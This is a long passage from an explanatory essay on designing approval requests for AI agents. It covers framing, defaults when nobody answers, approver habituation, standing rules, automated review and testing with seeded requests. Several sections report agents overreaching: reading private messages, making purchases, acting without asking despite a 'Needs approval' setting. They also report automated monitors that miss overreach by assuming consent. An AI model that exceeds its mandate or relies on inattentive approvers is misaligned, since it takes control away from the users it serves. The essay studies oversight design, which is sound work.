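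At 3 p.m., the running case resembles the disease problem. The request can describe the options in terms of losses: waiting loses $20,000 for certain, and deletion has a 98% chance of losing nothing. It can also describe them in terms of what is kept, so that waiting preserves the 2024 data for certain and deletion risks losing them. Both descriptions are true, but the first makes deletion sound better. It is unclear how strongly this wording would sway an approver, because the disease problem used a one-in-three chance and people may treat a 2% chance differently.

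### Rewriting a biased request

Suppose the agent writes "Deny and the task fails." The sentence describes a loss that follows from one answer and says nothing about the other answer. It is also false at noon, when the agent could archive the snapshots instead. A better version gives what the company gains and loses under every option:

- **Archive the snapshots.** The database keeps running and the company keeps the 2024 data. This costs $90 and takes about four hours.
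- **Delete the snapshots.** The database keeps running at no cost if no legal hold applies (98%). The company loses its only known copies of the 2024 data, and $400,000 if a hold does apply (2%).
- **Do nothing.** The 2024 data stay where they are. The database stops at about 6 p.m., which costs about $20,000.

Other phrases need similar repairs:

| Biased phrase | What is wrong with it | Rewritten |
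|---|---|---|
| "Free up 480 GB?" | It names only the gain | "Delete 12 snapshots permanently, which frees 480 GB?" |
| "This is 98% safe." | It leaves out what happens in the other 2% | "There is a 98% chance that no hold applies and a 2% chance of a $400,000 loss." |
| "Tidy up old snapshots" | It makes a permanent deletion sound like housekeeping | "Permanently delete the 12 snapshots from 2024" |
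| "Destroy company records?" | It frightens the approver without naming the records or the reason | "Permanently delete the 12 snapshots from 2024" |
| "Continue" and "Cancel" | The approver can't tell what "Cancel" would cancel: the deletion, the whole task or the message | "Delete", "Archive" and "Do neither" |

The fourth phrase is biased towards refusal, and a designer worried about unsafe approvals could easily overlook that bias. The phrase would lower the unsafe approval rate, but probably the legitimate approval rate too. Alarming words are useful only when they convey a fact, as "permanently" does here.

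The request should also describe the options in the same units and at the same level of detail. If it gave the outage as "$20,000" but the legal risk as "possible compliance issues", the approver would have to compare a number with a vague description. A company can check for remaining bias by swapping the wording and seeing whether the answers change.

### Choosing a default openly

No presentation is neutral, so one could object that all of this is futile. Some option has to come first, a sentence has to mention either the gain or the loss first, and something has to happen if nobody answers. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* makes the similar point that designers decide how a default works whether or not they are aware of it.

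The objection is right that no design is neutral, but designers can still have good or bad reasons for their choice. Even a request with no preselected button needs an outcome for when the approver never answers, and the company can choose that outcome by comparing how much harm each error would do.

The approval threshold is already based on that comparison, and it applies to a group of similar requests as well as to a single one. Acting on every unanswered request is worthwhile on average only if the share that would cause harm is below the threshold. For deletions like the one in the running case, the threshold is 5% if the only alternative is waiting and 0.0225% if archiving is available.

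Farronato and colleagues reached a different rule for cookies. They estimated that users would be best off if closing a banner meant accepting, because most people accept when the choice is clear. Lin (2026), in a later version of the paper, calls this defaulting to the preference of the majority. The rule is reasonable when wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing do about the same harm. It would be a bad rule for deletions, because even if 90% of requests deserved approval, approving the other 10% could do the company far more harm than the rest did it good.

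The company should set the default, since an agent that has misread its task could also choose the wrong default. The request should then tell the approver what the default is, because approvers may guess wrong. In the cookie experiment, 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, when most American websites treat it as acceptance. Closing the banner was also the second most common response in people's own browsing.

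Disclosing a default gives approvers only limited protection from it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which people were about as susceptible to a nudge when told about it. A company can therefore disclose a sensible default without making it less effective, but disclosure doesn't excuse a bad one. The same research found that nudges worked better when they pointed towards something people already wanted, which is a reason to worry about approvers who mainly want the message to disappear.

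### When nobody answers

The default on silence is what the agent does if nobody answers by the deadline. The running case needs one because archiving is possible for only two hours after the request arrives.

The deadline should come before the last possible moment. Archiving takes about four hours, but the slowest of the last 40 jobs took 4 hours 20 minutes. A job started at 2 p.m. could therefore finish at 6:20, after the volume had filled. With a 1:30 deadline, even a job that slow would finish by 5:50, and the agent would still have the temporary files in reserve.

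Suppose nobody has answered by 1:30. There is an even chance that the approver will answer between 2 and 6 p.m. and an even chance that they won't answer at all that day. A deputy, if asked at 1:30, has an 80% chance of answering before 2. All these chances are invented, but they show how the choices compare:

| Default on silence | What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent closes the request and the database stops | $20,000 |
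| Hold | The request stays open. A late answer can only choose between deleting and waiting | $14,000 |
| Copy the snapshots to the archive, but keep the originals until someone approves their removal | A late yes prevents the outage | $10,090 |
| Pass the request to a deputy, and refuse if the deputy is silent too | The deputy will probably choose archiving | $4,072 |
| Archive, and remove the originals after checking the copies | The database keeps running | $90 |

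Refusing is the most expensive choice in the table, although it looks cautious. Holding is cheaper, with an expected cost of $14,000 (half of $8,000 plus half of $20,000), because an approver who returns at 3 p.m. can still delete the snapshots at an expected cost of $8,000. If the approver could also get an answer from the legal department, the expected cost of holding would fall to $10,200.

Copying is the safest reversible step, since anyone can delete the copies later. It also gives the approver until shortly before 6 p.m. to approve the one part that can't be undone, whereas without the copies they would have to choose archiving by early afternoon. But if the approver never replies, there will still be an outage, and the company will already have paid $90 for the copies.

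Passing the request to the deputy works well if they know enough to decide. But the deputy may not answer either, so the agent should ask them at 1 p.m., while there is still time, and have another default ready for 1:30.

Archiving is by far the cheapest default, but the agent isn't allowed to use it. The user told it to ask before touching any stored data other than temporary files, and getting no answer doesn't change that. An agent that acts outside its mandate because nobody objected has turned its request into a notice that the approver can veto. This moves it from level 5 to level 6 on the scale that Sheridan printed. The agent needs permission beforehand, for example through a written rule: "If a volume will fill within six hours and nobody answers, the agent may archive snapshots for up to $100. It must restore one from the archive and compare it with the original before removing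 any originals." That rule extends the mandate to a specific, limited action, and the people who wrote it had time to think.

A rule that lets the agent delete the snapshots just before 6 p.m. if nobody has replied would be hard to defend, even though its expected cost of $8,000 is less than that of refusing or holding. The 2% estimate is based on three cases, destroying evidence may be illegal, and nobody could reverse the mistake in the morning. The rule would also reward an agent for sending its most doubtful requests when nobody was there to read them. Acting without a reply is defensible when the step is cheap, limited and easy to reverse.

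If no rule covers archiving, the agent's mandate still allows it to ask the deputy and to delete the temporary files. Deleting the files would delay the outage until 6:30 and give the approver another half hour to choose archiving, but it would use up the reserve for a slow job.

Most requests are simpler because waiting does little harm. If an agent wants to send an invoice summary to an auditor and nobody answers, it can hold the email until the next day. A held request needs an expiry time so that nobody approves it days later, when it may no longer make sense. Treating no reply as a refusal is better when the agent's other work depends on the answer, because the agent can then plan without the action.

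The request should state its default next to the buttons. With the written rule in place, the line at noon could read: "If nobody answers by 1:30 p.m., the agent will archive the 12 snapshots for $90, as the storage rule allows. It will not delete them without a checked copy. Closing this message does not count as an answer."

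## How many requests to send and how long they should be

As requests pile up, an approver becomes more likely to click "Approve" without reading. Nobody can tell when this happens, although other people can notice when an approver never answers. A company has to decide the number of requests and their length together, because both use up the approver's limited attention.

### Approving by habit

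Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Neither figure shows how careful people were. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect approver will approve 97% of all commands. People also reject plans that they only want to change. To measure care, someone has to plant requests that should be refused and count how many are approved.

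Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which uses a model instead of a person to review each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

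The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Of the 116 dangerous commands the check missed, the testers refused six. Combining both sets of refusals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check approved legitimate commands. It also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

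The testers saw command prompts without a consequence statement or a list of options, so the result doesn't show how people would handle fuller requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of violating proposals even with the conventional prompt, but they made only twelve decisions each. Neither experiment shows how carefully people would read their fiftieth full-length request.

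### How repetition wears down attention

The decline during a session is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message they have seen many times. Habituation can start almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015, abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, 2015).

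Habituation also changes what people do, even when warnings are infrequent. In a field experiment reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018), 102 people downloaded and rated phone apps every weekday for three weeks. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, which was a reason to cancel the installation. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw one whose appearance kept changing.

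| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

A day or more without warnings partly restored people's caution. Nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the group with changing warnings either, and that group stayed much more careful.

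People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. They continued past only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, but past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about certificates, the files that prove a website's identity.

The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of its certificate warnings. People continued past it 81.8% of the time, and about half of them clicked within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings. People continued past those 57.4% of the time, and half of them clicked within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret the faster clicks on the more common error as a sign of fatigue. Another possible explanation for the difference is that an expired certificate surprises people because the website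 worked the day before.

Warnings about actions that carry no real risk use up attention that serious warnings need. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the list of permissions that Android phones showed before installing any app. In both an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. Just 3% of the survey's respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Felt and colleagues recommend dropping warnings about permissions that pose no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device.

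Changing a request's appearance at random would slow habituation, but it would also make the deadline or the list of options harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to keep the fields in a fixed order and give permanent actions a different look from routine ones. A second confirmation is less promising, because when Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, about 85% of users who reached the last click made it.

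### What an extra request costs

Sending a request is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, c the chance that the approver catches a harmful one, and H the loss. Let t be the cost of the approver's time, and a the cost of the attention that this request takes from later ones. Leaving aside mistaken refusals, the agent should ask when

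p × c × H > t + a.

Suppose a command has a 1% chance of doing $100 of damage. An approver who catches 13.6% of harmful commands prevents about 14 cents of damage on average by reviewing it. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took about 16 seconds to answer a conventional prompt. If the approver's time is worth $60 an hour, that review costs 27 cents, which is more than it saves.

Lost attention nearly doubles that cost. Suppose one session in a hundred contains a command that would cost the company $10,000. If 50 earlier prompts reduce the chance of catching it from 17% to 5%, they cost 0.01 × 0.12 × $10,000, or $12 per session, which is 24 cents per prompt. The full cost of asking is then about 51 cents. At a 1% risk, a prompt is justified only if the possible damage exceeds about $375. These amounts are invented, and the calculation assumes that the earlier prompts caused the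 whole decline.

In the running case, a tool that asked before every command would have interrupted the approver all morning. The agent had to measure the temporary files, search two places for other copies and do a trial run of the deletion. None of these steps changes anything, so the mandate should allow them all. The request about the snapshots would then be the first one the approver sees that day.

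### Standing rules that settle nothing

A company or user can reduce the number of requests by writing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a test of this that Ting Yan ran in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

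The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the system asked | Total time |
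|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automated check, then ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimates that the group using standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to review every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between standing rules and the automated check was less certain.

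The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They then approved most of the overreach they saw, and those approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

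It is unclear why people with rules approved so much more. They saw only the prompts their own rules sent back to them, so the decisions left to them may have been ones where people are unusually lenient. But this can't explain everything, because people with rules also let through more overreach in total. Choosing "ask" may have made them feel they had already been careful. The study also counts as overreach some actions that a user might welcome, such as a call to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed.

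The result complicates the advice to send fewer requests. Eighteen prompts in about two minutes are probably too few to cause the kind of decline Anthropic measured. Removing seven of them did not make people more careful with the rest, so a rule helps only with the requests it decides.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, and using their repeated answers to propose narrower rules. For example, the system could propose an "allow" rule for messages to one recipient but keep asking about new recipients. But repeated approvals may only reflect habit, so a system that learned from people who approve 97% of prompts could end up permanently allowing actions they approved without paying attention.

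Many users already write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which has nearly the same effect. The storage rule proposed in the running example is much narrower because it covers a single action costing up to $100.

### One request for several steps

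An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each command. In the running example, archiving takes at least 25 commands: twelve copies, one test restoration and twelve deletions. One request can cover all of them if it lists the snapshots, the order of the steps and what would make the agent stop, such as a restored copy that doesn't match the original. Anything outside the plan needs a new request.

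The evidence that people review plans better than individual prompts is indirect. Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as individual prompts, so they were at least willing to disagree with plans. That may be because a plan relates to what they want, while a command relates to how the agent does it. A plan also arrives before any work has been done, when changing course is easy. But Anthropic has not reported whether people catch dangerous steps hidden in a plan.

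Long tasks may need checkpoints as well. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause for a person to check its work. The model compares the time each check takes with the time needed to find an error later, correct it and redo the steps that followed. In the paper's image-editing task, each of twelve steps was right 91% of the time, so only about 32% of attempts (0.91¹²) would finish without an error.

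Suppose a task has twelve steps that take ten seconds each. If step 2 goes wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent must redo eleven steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. But if step 12 goes wrong, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier checkpoint has only added time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

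These results concern efficiency, and the model assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, but nobody can undo the deletion of a file's only copy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the archiving plan, that check fits naturally after the agent has tested a copy and before it removes the originals. More accurate agents need fewer checkpoints for steps that can be redone. If each step were right 99% of the time, about 89% of twelve-step tasks would finish without an error, so most checks would find nothing and approvers would begin to habituate.

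Grouping similar actions further reduces the number of requests, but a group's label can mislead. Android sorted permissions under headings, so an app with eight permissions might show only three warnings. In Felt and colleagues' laboratory study, people often read the heading and ignored the permission beneath it. One participant saw the permission to read the phone's contacts under the heading "Personal Information" and thought the app could also see passwords.

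An agent can safely group actions into one question only if they all deserve the same answer for the same reasons. Suppose an agent wants to delete 39 exported reports that it can generate again and one signed contract that exists nowhere else. "Delete 40 files" would hide the contract. The request should put the contract first, as its own question, and then cover the 39 reports in a second question. Software can look for such exceptions by comparing each item's type, age, owner and number of copies with the rest of the group.

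### Order and length

Clinicians face a similar problem when they tell a busy colleague about a patient. Many use the SBAR format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). The speaker states the immediate problem first, then the relevant history, their judgment of what is wrong, and what they want done.

Researchers examined a related format, I-PASS, in a large study of handovers, where one clinician passes responsibility for patients to another. The Hospitalist lists its five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the tasks still to be done, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a synthesis, in which the person taking over repeats the main points so that the other can correct any misunderstanding.

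Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff program at nine children's hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, and handovers took no longer, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026) points out that the study had no random assignment and no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed. The hospitals also introduced training, observation by senior staff and a campaign to keep the programme going, so the results support the programme as a whole but don't show how much the format contributed. The clinicians could also question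 each other, while an approver may have only the message.

SBAR still suits approval requests because each part prepares the reader for the next:

| Part | What the approver sees at once | What can go beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The decision, the deadline and what happens if nobody acts | Measurements and logs |
| Background | The user's instruction, the limit reached and any earlier steps that change the effect | The full instruction and trace |
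| Assessment | The exact action, the options, the doubt that could change the decision and what can be undone | The records behind each estimate |
| Recommendation | The agent's choice, a reason to check and the strongest objection | The calculation |

This format adds a headline above the quoted instruction so that an approver who has just left other work knows what the message is about. It also puts the recommendation after the facts, which suits serious decisions. When the action is easy to undo, the recommendation can move to the top and most of the rest can go. If an approver replies in free text, the agent can state what it understood before it acts, as in the last step of I-PASS.

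The second layer should hold only supporting evidence, because few people will open it. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Felt and colleagues never saw a participant read Android's longer explanations. Chrome named the type of certificate error in the main warning, and the share of people who continued differed by 24 points between types. Firefox showed the type only in a later dialog, where it made little difference.

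A company can send longer requests without taking more of approvers' time if it sends fewer of them. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, answering 50 conventional prompts takes about as long as answering 24 requests in the fuller format. None of these studies establishes an ideal number of words. A sensible limit for a serious decision is one screen without scrolling, and a minor, reversible action may need only two or three lines.

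### Should automated review replace most requests?

If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and software catches 89%, letting the software decide seems reasonable. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

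The check also makes mistakes on real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It might, for instance, treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

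Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At those rates, the check would block about eight dangerous actions and four harmless ones. If each block became an approval request, a person would see twelve requests instead of 1,000, and two-thirds would deserve refusal. Two dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them. But a person who reviewed all 1,000 and approved by habit, like Anthropic's testers, would have let through eight or nine of the ten dangerous actions.

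Yan's experiment shows why the twelve requests would still need careful design. The automated check in that study sent every case of overreach to a person, and seven of the ten prompts people saw were overreach. People still approved 46% of the overreach. The prompts described each action neutrally, in the same words for every group. A request that quoted the user's instruction and named the limit the agent had reached might do better, as the fuller designs did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

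Another objection is that users may not know what the software is deciding for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to automate decisions in ways that users could barely see or control.

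In one test, Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval". Claude still sometimes acted without asking, for example when it created a draft email, and the only way to prevent this was to block the tool. OpenAI's Codex had a visible switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

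Michael and Roesner assessed 21 systems proposed in research for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Some of this criticism applies less to Claude Code, where users can turn off automated review, read its default rules and add actions it must always block. But they still can't judge how well the rules work without seeing what the software allowed. A company that relies on automated review should therefore keep a readable record of the review decisions, including approvals, and let users require human approval for any tool or type of action they choose.

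Automated review makes the most sense for frequent, reversible actions, where a person would soon stop reading the requests, and the least sense when the decision depends on facts or values that the software lacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the running example, software could easily block the deletion, because the mandate forbids it. But it could not find out whether a colleague has scheduled maintenance on the archive service, or decide at 3 p.m. whether the company should risk destroying evidence to avoid a $20,000 outage.

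## A complete request and how to test it

It is noon in the running case, and the agent has to ask what to do about the 12 snapshots. A typical tool would show the approver a bare prompt:

> The database agent wants to run delete_snapshots("orders-2024-*").
>
> Approve / Deny

The approver can read this in a few seconds but has almost nothing to judge it by. If the company has adopted the storage rule for unanswered requests, a complete request could look like this:

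| Field | Text the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | The orders database will stop at about 6 p.m., when its disk fills. Choose by 1:30 p.m. |
| Your instruction | "Keep the orders database running. You may delete temporary files. Ask me before you touch any other stored data." |
| Limit reached | Snapshots are stored data. |
| Affected | 12 monthly snapshots from 2024 (list below), 480 GB. A search of the disk and backup storage found no copies. |
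| Archive | Copy them, test-restore one, then remove the originals. $90, 4 hours, start by 2 p.m. Restorable in 4 hours (tested last month). |
| Delete | Permanently loses the only known 2024 data. Free, or $400,000 if a legal hold applies. |
| Do neither | Data stay. Outage costs about $20,000. |
| Ruled out | Deleting only temporary files (gains 30 minutes); a bigger disk (contract limit). |
| Not known | Whether a hold applies. About 2%: an audit found 3 in 150 similar data sets. |
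| Agent's recommendation | Archive. It should finish by 4 p.m. Deleting would cost $8,000 on average. |
| Objection | There is probably no hold, so $90 may be wasted. |
| Would change this | Archive maintenance this afternoon. |
| No answer | At 1:30 the agent archives, as the storage rule allows. |
| Buttons | Archive / Delete / Do neither / Edit or ask |

The request has just under 200 words, counting the labels and buttons but not the list of snapshots beneath it. The agent wrote the 2% estimate, the recommendation, the objection and the line about maintenance. The other lines come from the user's message, the company's records and the system record, and each one links to its source. No button is selected by default.

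### The mistake each field prevents

| Field | What the approver might wrongly do without it |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Leave the message until after lunch, when archiving can no longer finish in time |
| Instruction and limit | Treat the deletion as routine cleanup that the agent is already allowed to do |
| List of snapshots | Approve a command that also deletes last night's snapshot |
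| Search for copies | Approve the deletion because a backup surely exists somewhere |
| Archive | Approve the deletion because a 2% risk is better than a certain outage |
| Do neither | Refuse everything without realising that this costs $20,000 |
| Ruled out | Reply "just enlarge the disk" and lose an hour |
| What can be restored | Delete now, expecting to recover the snapshots if the lawyers ask |
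| Not known | Assume that the agent has already checked for a legal hold |
| Recommendation and reason | Pick deletion in a hurry because it is the option marked "free" |
| Objection and what would change it | Choose archiving on an afternoon when the service is closed |
| No answer | Close the message, thinking that this stops the agent |
| A button for each option | Press "Deny" to save the data, and so block archiving too |

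Published advice on what to include is usually shorter. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends four items: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment, and a history of the agent's actions. In the running case, all four could be accurate and the approver could still approve deleting the snapshots, because none of them has to mention archiving.

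The list also leaves out the user's own words. Hossain and colleagues have some evidence that these matter, though it comes from testing their software, not people. Without the comparison to the user's restriction, the software caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning that an action is sensitive was a poor substitute for the user's restriction.

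Nobody has tested all of these fields together. Each field prevents a plausible mistake, but a 14-line request could cause a mistake if the approver skims it and misses the line that matters.

### What to cut

How much to cut depends first on whether the agent needs to ask at all. AWS sorts actions into three tiers. The agent simply carries out low-risk, reversible actions, carries out medium-risk ones while keeping the operator informed, and asks before high-risk or irreversible ones. Most minor requests should disappear this way. If the mandate still requires one, two lines can be enough:

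> Move 40 duplicate reports to the trash? Anyone can restore them for 30 days.
>
> Move / Keep

This request still states the exact action and the limit on undoing it. It leaves out the recommendation, objection and list of rejected options because a mistake would take someone a minute to fix.

An approver with one minute is harder to serve, because the stakes stay the same. Reading the full request takes most of that minute. Suppose the approver opens it at 1:25, on the way into a meeting. The request could shrink to this:

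> The orders database will stop at about 6 p.m. Archive 12 snapshots from 2024 for $90? The company can restore them later.
>
> Deleting them is free but permanent, with a 2% chance of a $400,000 loss. Doing neither means a $20,000 outage.
>
> Do you know of any archive maintenance this afternoon?
>
> Archive / Delete / Do neither

The short version drops the quoted instruction, the audit, the rejected options and the objection. It keeps the three outcomes and the one question the agent can't answer but the approver might. This works because archiving is clearly the best option. At 3 p.m., when the choice is between deleting and waiting, no 60-word message would let someone decide responsibly in a minute, so the agent should ask a deputy who has more time.

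### Testing with seeded requests

A company can find out whether a request works by using seeded requests, which are test requests with a known right answer that it places among real ones and never carries out. The test has six steps:

1. Write the seeded requests in pairs that differ in one fact. In one request, the agent wants to delete 12 old snapshots that also exist in another storage system. In its twin, no other copies exist. The approver should approve the first and refuse the second.
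2. Ask two people who know the work, and who will not take the test, to decide the right answers separately, using only what an approver could know. Discard any request on which they disagree.
3. Hide some pairs from the designers, so that they can't adjust the request to suit the test. Hossain and colleagues did this when they tested their software, using 12 of their 36 pairs for development and keeping 24 for the evaluation.
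4. Tell approvers that the company runs tests, but not when. Reveal each seeded request as soon as they answer it, so that nobody calls the legal department about an imaginary hold.
5. Record the answer, the time it took, how confident the approver was, and their reply to a question about what the action would do.
6. Repeat the test with the same facts but different wording, order and defaults.

The good requests are used to measure the legitimate approval rate. A few of the bad requests should also contain an error in the consequence statement and a link to the event that contradicts the statement. Hossain and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it.

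The company needs all of the measurements because one can improve when another does not. If it measured only speed, it would adopt the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, which made review faster but hardly improved accuracy.

Researchers often assess confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the result. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, so lower is better. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants scored 0.210 with the conventional prompt, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger.

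Most of that improvement came from people being right more often. If everyone using the prompt had stated the group's accuracy, 68.3%, as their confidence every time, they would have scored about 0.217. Doing the same with the ledger, where accuracy was 80.8%, would have given a score of about 0.155. To measure calibration by itself, a company should calculate the expected calibration error.

### Swapping the presentation

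In the last step, the company changes the presentation and leaves the facts alone:

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "A 98% chance that no hold applies" | "A 2% chance that a hold applies" |
| Order | Archive comes first | Delete comes first |
| Default | No button selected | "Delete" selected |

These three changes make eight combinations. Each approver should see a given seeded request only once, in a randomly chosen combination. Every answer counts towards all three comparisons, so testing three changes takes no more answers than testing one, as long as the changes don't affect each other. Preselecting "Delete" is safe here because the software never carries out a seeded request.

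If approvals change when the facts don't, the presentation is affecting decisions, though small differences can be due to chance. If approvers approved 20 of 40 bad requests with one button order and 10 of 40 with the other, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but it could easily explain a difference between 14 and 10. When a difference is real, the company should use the version with the better pair of error rates. It should also look for a decisive fact that approvers are overlooking, since people who have noticed a $400,000 risk should be less influenced by which button comes first.

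### Activity and confidence are not checking

An experiment with a coding agent suggests that neither counting the links approvers open nor asking whether they feel sure is a reliable substitute for seeded requests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but still passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

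Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They did not fail through idleness, since they went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71. The losses came at later stages:

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
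| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. To discover this, a participant had to try something like a charge with an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. Five times, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't see what it meant.

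Confidence was even less useful. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. In the first round, their average rating was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the difference may be the time the repair took. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, which a log of clicks and keystrokes would not record.

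These participants were checking finished code that they could run and edit, whereas an approver usually can't try out a deletion first. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a company should use the same seeded requests for every version it compares. Otherwise, a version could look better only because its bad requests were easier to spot.

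The experiment also suggests asking approvers, "What would the company no longer have tomorrow if you approved this?" They can answer correctly only if they have understood the consequence, whereas "Did you check the list?" measures only whether they looked at it.

The order of the seeded requests may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the effect holds for approvers, an obviously dangerous seeded request would make them briefly more alert, and placing a subtle one right after it would overstate how well they normally catch subtle dangers. Several ordinary requests should go between the two.

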